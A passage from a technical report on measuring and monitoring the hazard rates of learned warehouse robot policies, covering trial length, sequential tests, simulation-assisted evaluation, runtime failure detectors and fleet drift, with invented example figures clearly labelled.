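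Anwar and colleagues also used their predictions to choose which tests to run next. Their program prioritised tests where its predictions disagreed most, and avoided those that required someone to rearrange the scene. This took less effort than random testing to estimate average performance, but was barely better at estimating the full range of outcomes. That is a drawback for safety because injuries are among the rarest outcomes. A warehouse could still use the method to find commands that often fail, and watch those closely for danger.

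### When the instruction hardly affects the robot

All these methods assume that a robot does what the instruction asks. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested that assumption by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies went for the object they had learned to pick up in that scene in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts, and for the object named in the instruction in only 0.5 to 13 percent.

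Real robots did much the same. π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8 percent of attempts and the requested one in 10.8 percent. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2 and 4.2 percent. If these results applied to a robot running π0.5 that had learned to fetch a knife from a particular counter, a person who asked it for the mug beside the knife would usually get the knife.

The researchers also replaced whole instructions with random sentences. On LIBERO's longer tasks, π0.5 still completed the original task 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent with the correct instruction. On the tasks with varied goals, where the same scene can call for several different actions, its success rate fell from 98.0 to 11.7 percent. Policies therefore use the instruction more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Earlier experiments with LIBERO-PRO showed that some policies repeat memorised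 movements when a scene changes.

The models' internal activity does contain information about the new instruction. Simple classifiers trained on that activity in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 could identify the requested object almost perfectly. But the instruction had little influence on the movements that followed. By one measure, it accounted for about 10 percent of the input to π0.5's choice of movements on the real robot, and most of the rest came from the camera images and the robot's position. Training on particular scenes also made the model's internal activity depend more on the scene and less on the requested object, though the researchers don't claim that this causes the failures. Policies trained on scenes with many different instructions might do better.

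If a robot ignores its instructions, its hazard rate depends mostly on the scene. In a familiar aisle, its old rate might carry over well to a new command, because the robot would do what it always did there. But it would also ignore a command to put something down, and safeguards that only check commands would be less effective. SafeGate, for instance, analyses a command before the robot moves. It might correctly approve a request for a plastic cup, but that approval would not cover the robot reaching for a knife instead.

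### Grouping tasks by how they could hurt someone

Operators can't measure a hazard rate for every instruction, and a single rate for all instructions would hide large differences. A workable compromise is to group tasks by hazard mechanism, meaning how they could injure someone. The seven task templates from Fan and colleagues are a starting point. They include placing an object on a surface, opening something with a hinge or slide, and turning a knob, and Fan and colleagues use the template to decide which limits apply. A real site would also need groups for heat, liquids, blades, and handing things to people.

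The table applies this to commands that staff at site F might request. The commands and figures are invented.

| Command (invented) | How it could hurt someone | Fleet evidence (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a tote to a middle shelf | Arm hits someone, tote lands on a foot | 6 events in 12,000 hours of shelf work | Accept |
| Move a tote to the top shelf | Tote falls on someone's head | None | Test first |
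| Bring the coffee urn | Scald | None, and the log doesn't count spills | Refuse |
| Cut the tape on this box | Cut | None, and the log doesn't count light contact | Refuse |
| Bring that tote and the box cutter | Any of the injuries from a tote, or a cut | Totes only | Refuse |

A command that combines two jobs should be assigned the hazards of both, because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm when deciding whether to accept a command. Fan and colleagues instead drop a limit for a whole task that combines two templates if either part makes that limit inapplicable. This avoids false alarms, but they acknowledge that it can miss real violations.

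The managers then measure each group separately. The shelf group's rate is 0.50 events per 1,000 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 1.09. That interval applies to the mix of shelf commands the robots have already carried out. A new command in the group could be much worse than average, as the command for the bowl next to the cookie box was. The other nine commands tested with it would have gone into the same group, and a tester who tried only the bowl on the stove would have seen 20 safe attempts out of 20.

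Tests should cover many commands within a group, even if each gets only a few attempts. In OpenVLA's results for the ten bowl tasks, the correlation between attempts at the same task is about 0.17. At that correlation, 200 attempts spread over ten tasks give about as precise an estimate of the group's average as 48 attempts at 48 different tasks.

The robot must be kept from carrying out commands outside the measured groups. The invented fleet's software rejects anything but its 12 commands, which is crude but easy to check. If staff could word requests freely, a program would have to assign each request to a group and refuse those that fit none, and it would make mistakes. If staff made 50 requests a day that should be refused and the program let 2 percent through, the robot would attempt one unmeasured task a day on average. Physical measures are a useful second barrier. For example, box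 cutters can be locked in a drawer so the robot can't bring them, and the robot can have a gripper that can't hold the coffee urn's handle, so it can't pick up the urn and spill the coffee.

Before relying on any of this, the managers should test whether the robot follows a changed instruction. They could put a tote and a dummy box cutter within its reach, ask for each in turn, and count how often it takes the wrong one. If it often does, the risk depends on everything within its reach, and the managers should group scenes as well as commands.

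The software should also log the requests it refuses. If staff ask for the top shelf forty times a week and the coffee urn twice, requests for the top shelf are the group to measure next.

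## Testing at the new site before relying on the estimate

The estimates for site F all come from other buildings, and they assume, for example, that lorry drivers are no harder to work around than trained staff. A trial at site F can check the estimates directly. Suppose the managers of this invented site will rely on the robots only if a trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard rate is below 1 event per 1,000 hours.

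### How long the trial has to run

By the rule of three, the trial needs 3,000 hours without an event. Ten robots working 16 hours a day would take 19 days.

Borrowing evidence from the invented fleet seems to shorten the required testing a lot. Used as a prior for site F, the illustrative gamma distribution is equivalent to observing two events in 4,000 hours. After $T$ thousand event-free hours, the 95th percentile for site F's rate is $4.74/(4+T)$ events per thousand hours, which falls to 1 after about 740 hours.

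But this prior is too optimistic for site F, which will have people nearby more often than most of the fleet's sites. If the site's true rate is 0.90, as calculated by reweighting, a 740-hour trial has a 51 percent chance of recording no events. If robots are three times as dangerous around lorry drivers, the true rate is 1.33 and the chance is still 37 percent.

The two trials also use "95 percent confidence" in different senses, which *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) distinguishes. In the classical sense, a site whose rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. In the Bayesian sense, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, given the prior. A site with a rate of exactly 1 would pass the 740-hour trial 48 percent of the time, so the reliability of the Bayesian statement depends on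 the prior.

A fairer prior accounts for how often people are nearby. The earlier model that did so gave site F an average rate of 0.90 and a 95th percentile of about 1.7. With that prior, the managers need about 3,300 event-free hours from the trial, slightly more than with no borrowed evidence, because the fleet's record suggests that site F's rate will be close to the limit.

They could also allow a few events, as long as they set the number beforehand. The table gives site F's chance of passing at three possible true rates.

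| Events allowed | Hours needed | Passes if true rate is 0.1 | Passes if 0.3 | Passes if 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 41% | 7% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 58% | 7% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% | 79% | 8% |

A site with a rate of 0.9 meets the target but would almost always fail the trial. A trial would have to run for roughly 600,000 hours to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.9 from a rate of 1. If the managers believe their estimate, they should reduce the hazard before the trial, for instance by putting a barrier between the robots and the lorry drivers.

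The trial also has to include a realistic number of people. At the fleet's rates, 3,000 hours of night shifts with nobody nearby would have a 73 percent chance of producing no events, however dangerous the robots were during the day.

### Exact bounds and Hoeffding bounds

For failures counted per attempt, the choice of formula can matter more than the number of attempts. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any measurement with known limits. If a share $\hat p$ of $N$ attempts fail, it gives an upper bound on the failure probability of

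$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. After 10,000 attempts without a failure, the 95 percent bound is 1.2 percent. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is $1-\delta^{1/N}$ when nothing has failed, or 0.03 percent. To show that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 clean attempts with the exact bound and 1.5 million with Hoeffding's.

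Hoeffding's bound is so loose here because it allows for the largest variance possible within the limits, which occurs when about half the attempts fail. At that failure rate, the two bounds nearly agree.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a buyer who can run a vendor's policy but can't inspect it. It uses both the exact bound, for failures, and Hoeffding's inequality, for average reward. The team tested simulated robots for 10,000 episodes in each setting, with a joint confidence level of 90 percent across nine noise levels. When no episode failed, the bound on the failure rate was 0.04 percent. One policy had an average reward of 26.45 and a guaranteed minimum of −273.54. The gap of 300 implies that they allowed for a reward range of 20,000, which makes the guarantee useless even after 10,000 episodes.

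The exact bounds changed decisions. One simulated car failed in 4.6 percent of episodes, below the 5 percent limit, but its policy was rejected because the upper bound was 5.1 percent. Another robot passed with failures in 2.9 percent of episodes, then failed in 38.9 percent once the researchers added moderate sensor noise. Passing in a simulator without sensor noise would therefore have been a poor guide to how the robot would perform at a site with dusty sensors.

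GS and colleagues also sensibly suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, but the exact bound assumes that the number of attempts is fixed in advance. Suppose site F's managers plan a 3,000-hour trial and, after each event, extend it to the next length at which they could pass, up to three events. A site with a true rate of exactly 1 would then pass about 11 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

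### Sequential tests

*AnyRank* (2026) links this problem to p-hacking, in which researchers keep collecting data until a result looks significant. Sequential tests solve it by using a stricter threshold that stays valid however often someone checks. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes one kind of sequential test as a gambler who starts with capital of 1 and bets that the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the capital doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

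For site F, the managers could bet on a rate of 0.3 against the limit of 1. After $n$ events in $T$ thousand hours, the capital is

$$K = 0.3^{\,n}\, e^{0.7T}.$$

The capital grows while the robots run without an event, and each event cuts it to 30 percent of its value. The site passes when the capital reaches 20, which takes 4,280 hours without an event and another 1,720 for each event. Being able to check every day therefore adds 1,280 hours in the best case, but the site can still pass after an event. If the true rate is 0.3, the site will eventually pass, after 8,800 hours on average. The managers have to choose the 0.3 before they start. They can stop at any time if the robots seem too dangerous, since giving up early can't cause a wrong approval.

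*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes another method. At each step, the method calculates the probability that an ordinary fixed-length test would succeed if the remaining data came from a system that doesn't meet the claim. The trial can stop once that probability passes a threshold.

Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, can reduce the number of trials in robot experiments. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a comparison of two policies on five real tasks, with 50 trials per policy per task. Sequential testing would have saved 16 to 25 percent of the 500 trials when they were scored only as success or failure, and about 45 percent with partial credit for completed steps. These savings depend on the original 50, an arbitrary number. The test shows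 which policy is better on average, not how often either one is dangerous. But site F's managers could use it with measurements such as braking distance, and might find out within days whether the robots need more distance to stop on the polished floor than at site A. These methods all need independent trials, so they can't compensate for running the same aisle fifty times.

A company that retests after every software update faces the same problem on a longer timescale. If each test has a 5 percent risk of approving an unsafe update, twenty tests of unsafe updates would produce one wrong approval on average. Tangri and Calliess fix a total risk and divide it among all future tests, with shares that begin at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 and never add up to more than 1. If site F split its 5 percent this way, the first three tests would need 3,690, 4,790 and 5,480 event-free hours. Their full method wastes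 less of the total risk because it reuses the share from each update that passes in later tests.

Tangri and Calliess's method also tests an update before it controls the robot. It takes logs from the current policy at the real site and gives more weight to action sequences that the new policy would be more likely than the current one to choose. A poor simulator may lead to worse updates and so increase the data needed, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method can't help with the first opening, when site F has no logs from a safe policy. Tangri and Calliess evaluated it only on simulated robots, with a second simulator standing in for the real site, and they name the amount of data it needs as its main limitation. It also assumes the site's conditions stay fixed.

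### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but the simulator may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. They run $n$ trials both on the real robot, with scores $Y_i$, and in simulation, with scores $f_i$. They then run $N$ more in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average is

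$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The last term corrects the simulator's average error. However many simulations they run, the estimate can't be more precise than that correction, so the method helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$ does. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, this requires a correlation of

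$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y},$$

or more than 0.5 when the two vary equally.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real scores, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20 percent. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no reduction. To get the higher correlations, they averaged each simulated score over slightly different starting positions and used the same random seed as in the real trial.

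Simulation is likely to save far fewer real test hours when the hazard is rare. If a simulator leaves out the reflections on site F's floor, the resulting collisions will appear only in real testing. Ruling out an omitted hazard that occurs once per 1,000 hours still takes about 3,000 real hours.

Simulators that learn to generate video from recorded robot data are quick to set up for a new building and can be cheap to run. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated the RoboArena comparison for eight policies in 100 hours on one type of graphics processor and got a similar ranking. *DreamFAR* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between real and simulated progress, but it compared only six averages of 32 episodes each. Averages usually correlate better than individual trials, so this figure doesn't show that the simulator would pass the test above.

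The errors also tend to be dangerous because they overstate the robot's performance. DreamFAR's simulator generally showed more progress than the real robot made. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. On the trend line fitted to those models' results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed 9 percent of the time. DreamTrue's own model nearly removed this bias, but its reference results came from a conventional simulator, not real robots. A model that wrongly shows a successful grasp may also wrongly show the arm missing a bystander, so the managers should use such simulators to choose what to test and base approval on hours of real operation.

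### Opening in stages

A trial exposes people to the hazard it is measuring. At a rate of 0.90, the 4,280 hours of the sequential test would produce about four events on average. The managers can limit the harm by starting with few robots at low speed under close supervision, as in the table below.

| Stage (invented) | Robots | Speed | Attendants | Hours | What it can reveal |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
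| 1 | 2 | Half | One per robot | 300 | Gross faults, such as misjudged distances on the polished floor |
| 2 | 5 | Full | One for all five | 700 | How often people are really nearby |
| 3 | 16 | Full | One for every eight | 4,280 or more | The hazard rate in normal operation |

Starting slowly is most justified when confidence rests on analysis. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose safety analysis puts the probability of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, which safe operation under strict monitoring gradually reduces. Strigini also recommends a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. If a low speed limit guaranteed a probability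 of 1 in 10,000 even if the analysis was wrong, the overall probability would fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow. Their "confidence bootstrapping" starts from a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. It makes the most pessimistic assumption about the failure rate otherwise, as in conservative Bayesian inference. If the system has already run for some time without a mishap, the chance of none in the next $k$ times as much operation is at least

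$$\min_{0\le x\le 1}\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

With a starting belief of $P = 0.92$, safe past operation supports 95 percent confidence in about five times as much safe future operation. For example, if two robots work safely for eight weeks, that would justify running ten robots for the next eight. With $P = 0.82$, it supports only an equal amount, so the result depends heavily on the starting belief.

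A fleet that keeps growing uses up this allowance sooner. In one example, five factory or mine vehicles run for two years, and then ten more start each month. The period covered by the 95 percent confidence drops to 10 months before it recovers. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps that period above 15 months.

Site F can't use this method for hazardous events in general. The fleet has already had 15, so the probability that it has no dangerous fault is zero. The method might work for serious injuries if a simple, independent device stops the robot whenever someone comes too close. Bishop and colleagues consider a high $P$ plausible for such devices in controlled places like factories. Even then, the first serious injury would remove all the confidence. The method also assumes that neither the robots nor their use changes.

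### Why supervised hours count for less

Only stage 3 of the plan has the staffing and speed that the managers intend to keep, so only its hours should count towards the test. Suppose site F would have 1.5 events per 1,000 hours without attendants, and close supervision prevents two thirds of them. The observed rate would then be 0.5 per 1,000 hours, and a 3,000-hour trial would have a 22 percent chance of recording no events, compared with 1 percent without attendants.

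Counting the events that attendants probably prevented would depend on the uncertain reconstructions that Salako and Muhammad describe. Interventions also end situations early. If an attendant always frees a robot that gets stuck between two racks, the trial provides no evidence about how the robot behaves when it tries to free itself near people.

Low speed has a similar effect. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so a bump that would exceed the 100-newton threshold at full speed may not count as an event. The lower speed also gives people more time to step aside. Recording the force of every contact, however light, lets engineers estimate which ones would have been hazardous at full speed, but they can't tell who would have failed to step aside.

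Early supervised operation is still useful because a bad result transfers better than a good one. Three events in 300 slow, closely watched hours would be a strong reason not to continue, while zero events would justify only moving to stage 2. Likewise, passing stage 3 with one attendant for every eight robots doesn't cover operation with one for every twenty, so a later cut in staffing needs its own trial.

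## Detecting on the robot that conditions have left the covered range

A successful trial at site F is evidence about the conditions during the trial. If somebody later hangs a mirror at a blind corner, or the afternoon sun starts to reach the racks in March, the measured hazard rate may stop applying that day. A robot can check for such changes by comparing measured values of listed attributes, such as light or payload, with set limits. It can also run a learned detector, a second program trained to flag unfamiliar camera images or behaviour that tends to end in failure.

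### Direct checks of listed attributes

A robot can check some limits in the invented fleet's operational design domain (ODD) as it works. The wrist sensor weighs every tote, the laser scanner and badge reader count people, and the robot's position on its map shows whether it has entered an unsurveyed aisle. Other tests in the ODD are done too rarely to catch changes during a shift. A light-meter reading at the start of a shift won't show the change in light when somebody opens a loading door at noon, so the robot would need its own light sensor.

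Each check needs two sets of limits, one for the permitted range (200 to 1,000 lux for light) and one for the covered range (250 to 800 lux). A reasonable rule would be for the robot to slow down outside the covered range, log how long it works there, and stop work outside the permitted range.

Separate limits on each condition can miss dangerous combinations of conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* uses simulated runs of an automated parking system to learn combined limits. For one range of light, fog and sun angle, one learned rule allows speeds only up to about 44 km/h. Another rule contradicts it by allowing speeds above 57 km/h in the same conditions if there is little rain. An engineer should therefore read learned limits before a robot uses them.

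The parking system also feeds its current readings into a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, to calculate a confidence level for its obstacle detector. Experts choose the initial probabilities, so at first the result largely reflects their judgement.

Direct checks transfer well between sites because a light sensor works the same way in any building. But they cover only the attributes on the fleet's list, which doesn't include mirrors.

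### A failure predictor, step by step

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a learned detector that needs no examples of failure. It calculates two scores each time the policy plans its next movements.

One score measures how unfamiliar the view is. The policy already condenses its camera images into an embedding $e$, and FIPER passes this to two neural networks. Network $g$ has random weights that never change. Network $f$ has learned to copy $g$'s output, but only on embeddings from successful runs. The score is the gap between them,

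$$s_{\text{view}} = \lVert f(e) - g(e) \rVert ,$$

which tends to be larger for views unlike those that $f$ trained on.

The other score measures how undecided the policy is. These policies generate movements partly at random, so FIPER can request a batch of 30 to 256 alternative plans for the same view. For each future time step, it divides space into cells and finds the share $p_c$ of plans that put the robot's hand in cell $c$. It then calculates the entropy,

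$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

and adds up the entropies of all the steps in the plan. If 16 of 32 plans pass an obstacle on the left and 16 on the right, filling two cells, the entropy at that step is 1 bit. If all 32 land in different cells, it is 5 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute, because it can be high in the first case too, even though the policy has two perfectly good plans.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent time steps, so a single odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

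### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets each threshold using $M$ successful calibration runs in familiar conditions. Römer and colleagues used 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. In the simplest version, they take the highest total from each run, sort these from lowest to highest, and use the $k$-th as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

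and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm during a successful run. With 50 runs and $\delta$ at 10 percent, $k$ is 46. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its highest total is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 46th value is therefore 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds can only lower this.

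Ten calibration runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, because the next run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, since the calibration runs include no failures. It applies only to familiar conditions, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states the same limit for its own detector.

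### Results in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Römer and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions in ways such as using blocks of different sizes, moving target boxes and twisting a rope. The last two columns below combine familiar and unfamiliar runs.

| Task | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 89% | 57% | 75% | 43% |
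| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 60% | 36% | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 40% | 29% | 98% | 56% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | Not tested | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Not tested | 67% | 100% | 7% |

In the sorting task, the failure rate rose from 11 to 43 percent in unfamiliar conditions, and FIPER missed a quarter of all failures. Its perfect scores on the real tasks are based on very few failures. The pretzel task had about ten, and detecting all ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69 percent.

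On average, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but wrongly flagged 35 percent of successes, although it was set to flag only 1 to 10 percent. These results use a simpler threshold that gives earlier warnings but has no conformal guarantee. Two conformal thresholds still flagged 13 and 16 percent of successes, and caught only 59 and 72 percent of failures. The researchers attribute the excess false alarms to the unfamiliar runs, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

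Flagging 35 percent of successful moves would be unworkable in a warehouse. If 16 robots each moved 30 totes an hour, two attendants would get nearly 170 false alarms an hour. Even a 5 percent rate would produce 24 an hour, and staff would soon start clearing alarms without looking.

If a failure could directly endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. This rule caught 93 to 100 percent of failures, depending on the type of threshold, but also flagged 57 to 95 percent of successes.

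### Erratic plans and stalled tasks

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a monitor called Sentinel with two parts. The first, STAC, checks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans where they cover the same future time steps, and raises an alarm if they differ too much over the course of a run. The second sends video to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, because a robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place.

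In simulated tests where most failures were of this calmer kind, STAC alone caught 44 percent of failures and the full Sentinel monitor caught 93 percent. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes.

GPT-4o, the vision-language model, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Newer models may be faster, but a person walking at the ODD's limit of 2 metres per second covers the last 3 metres to the robot in 1.5 seconds. Agia also notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them. A warehouse would still need a separate device that stops the robot when somebody comes too close.

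A detector's results also depend on its settings. Agia and colleagues report that STAC's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was above 90 percent on the T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues got 71 percent using runs that Agia's team had published, but they replaced STAC's running total with a sliding window and averaged the results over ten threshold settings.

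### Unfamiliar conditions and dangerous ones

An unfamiliar scene can be harmless. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia tested three detectors that measure only how much the robot's images differ from familiar ones. With familiar boxes, these detectors wrongly flagged 2 to 5 percent of successes. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded 41 percent of the time, but all three detectors flagged every success. Different versions of STAC flagged between 3 and 15 percent of these successes.

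*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports another possible example. A simulated robot had no failures in 100 attempts with altered colours in its images, which is surprising because the same policy failed 43 times in 100 with the original colours.

Hazardous events can also happen in familiar conditions. All 15 of the invented fleet's hazardous events happened in its covered conditions, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would have prevented none of them. For example, a trained worker might step backwards out of a rack bay in good light, as staff do hundreds of times a week, and be hit because the robot is half a metre closer than usual. The detector would not flag this because nothing about the scene is new. Such a detector helps decide whether the old hazard rate still applies, but the robot needs other safeguards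 against the hazards included in that rate.

### Detectors may not transfer either

The main weakness of learned detectors is that their miss and false-alarm rates, like the robot's failure rate, are averages over the test conditions. Engineers who measure those rates at sites A to E learn how the detector performs in the conditions where it is needed least. At site F, the change that makes the policy fail may also make the detector miss the failure.

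*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer. Its detector learns to distinguish failed runs from successful ones using the internal state of a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change. The table gives the detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

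| Test | Trained on simulated runs of seven tasks | After further training on labelled runs from the new setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| New runs of the same tasks | 84% | Not applicable |
| Three new simulated tasks | 66% | 76% |
| PIPER X arm, VLA-JEPA policy | 73% | 96% |
| SO-101 arm | 58% | 83% |
| Franka arm, π0-FAST policy | 52% | 76% |

On the Franka arm, the original detector was barely better than guessing. Further training helped, but each round used about 620 labelled runs, including failures, and a warehouse that is about to open doesn't have that data. The scores for the PIPER X and SO-101 arms also overstate the detector's usefulness, because they use the last moments of each recorded run, when the detector can recognise a failure but it may be too late to prevent it.

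On the three new simulated tasks, a version of STAC that used no labelled failures scored 68 percent, slightly above FARM. On the familiar tasks it scored 58 percent, far below FARM. A comparison only in covered conditions could therefore lead a company to choose the wrong detector for a new site.

A failure detector can become less accurate when the type of visual disturbance changes. Mahato and Ren trained one on the internal activity of the VLA model OpenVLA, recorded while a black rectangle hid part of each image. In failed runs, it distinguished the steps just before failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 97 percent. When they shifted the images instead of covering part of them, the AUROC fell to 69 percent. The 97 percent may be too high, because the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. On unaltered images, the detector averaged 3.3 warnings per run.

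*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the problem by adding runs with extra objects in view or reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. It reports F1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot, adding these runs raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0. Flagging every π0 run as a failure would have scored 0.73.

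Site F's engineers could use the same approach and include runs on the polished floor. They should also measure the detector's miss rate there by staging changes, for example with a mirror, a dim lamp or a dummy in a driver's jacket. If the detector caught all of 59 independent staged changes, they could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of changes of that kind. The result wouldn't cover changes they hadn't thought to stage.

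### How misses change the hazard rate

Suppose the robots spend a share $u$ of their hours outside the covered conditions, and the detector misses a share $m$ of that time. Let $\lambda_c$ be the hazard rate in covered conditions, $\lambda_u$ the rate when the robot carries on in uncovered ones, and $\lambda_s$ the rate during its response to an alarm. The overall rate is

$$\lambda = (1-u)\lambda_c + u\left[m\lambda_u + (1-m)\lambda_s\right].$$

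For invented site F, $\lambda_c$ is the earlier estimate of 0.90 events per 1,000 hours. Suppose that 5 percent of hours fall outside the covered conditions, and that the rate in those hours is 10 events per 1,000 hours if the robot keeps operating and 0.1 if it responds.

| Share of uncovered time missed (invented) | Events per 1,000 hours |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| 100%, or no detector | 1.36 |

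Site F stays below its limit of 1 event per 1,000 hours if the detector misses 10 percent of the uncovered time there, a rate engineers might have measured at the old sites. If the detector misses half, the site exceeds the limit, even with the same policy. An alarm that comes after the robot has hit someone counts as a miss.

The formula assumes that the missed hours are no more dangerous than the other uncovered hours. If the detector misses 10 percent of the uncovered time but that time contains half the danger, the overall rate is again 1.11. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about a delivery drone, for which failing to detect a distant bird matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree. Staged tests should therefore include the changes most likely to injure someone, and the engineers should report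 the miss rate for those changes separately.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitors indicate that a learned component is unreliable. Standing still is also an action, and it has its own hazards. For example, their drone might respond to an alarm by landing on a busy road.

A warehouse robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. The responses below are invented examples for site F, whose engineers would have to test each one.

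| Situation when the alarm sounds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Light is at 900 lux, permitted but not covered | Continue at half speed and log the time | The change is small and the robot can measure it |
| View is unfamiliar, gripper is empty, aisle is quiet | Stop and call an attendant | Waiting there adds little danger |
| Tote is above head height | Lower it slowly, then stop | Stopping would leave the load overhead |
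| Arm is pressing someone against a rack | Release the force and back away | Stopping could keep the person trapped |
| Camera is dazzled in a forklift aisle | Move slowly to a marked bay using the laser scanner | A forklift could hit a stationary robot |

The robot's response shouldn't rely on the component that caused the alarm. If glare has dazzled the camera, a robot that uses it to find the marked bay could still hit someone on the way. If the laser scanner is also unreliable, stopping with warning lights on may be the least bad choice, and staff then need a procedure for keeping forklifts away.

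The robot also needs a rule for starting again. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot's inputs are correlated over time, so low sun that dazzles the camera now will probably still dazzle it a minute later. A robot that resumed as soon as its score dropped below the threshold could stop and start all afternoon. Site F's managers could require the light to stay within limits for ten minutes, or an attendant to find and fix the cause. Time the robot spends responding to an alarm still counts as exposure. The robot should log every alarm, the readings at the time and its response, which also helps engineers look for trends across the fleet.

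## Detecting drift across the fleet and acting on it

The records of many robots can reveal changes that are too slow, or involve events too rare, to notice on one robot. If the share of hours with people nearby rises by one percentage point a month, every hour still looks normal. A larger invented fleet of 100 robots at 33 warehouses works 10,000 hours a week in total and has 4 hazardous events a week. Each robot has an event about every 25 weeks, so nobody could tell from one robot's log that the rate had doubled. The combined log could show it within a month or so.

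### Changed conditions or a changed failure rate

Drift is a lasting change in operating conditions, or in the failure rate, after deployment. Suppose the larger fleet has the same failure rates as the original five warehouses, both with people nearby and without, and people are nearby for 23 percent of its hours. If that share rose to just over half, the fleet would have 8 events a week instead of 4, although the robots would be no more dangerous in either condition. A bad policy update that doubled both rates would also produce 8 events a week.

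If only the mix of conditions has changed, the old failure rates for each condition still apply, and the managers can reweight them to match the new mix and perhaps keep people further from the robots. If the rates themselves have changed, reweighting the old ones gives a wrong answer, and someone has to find out what made the robots more dangerous.

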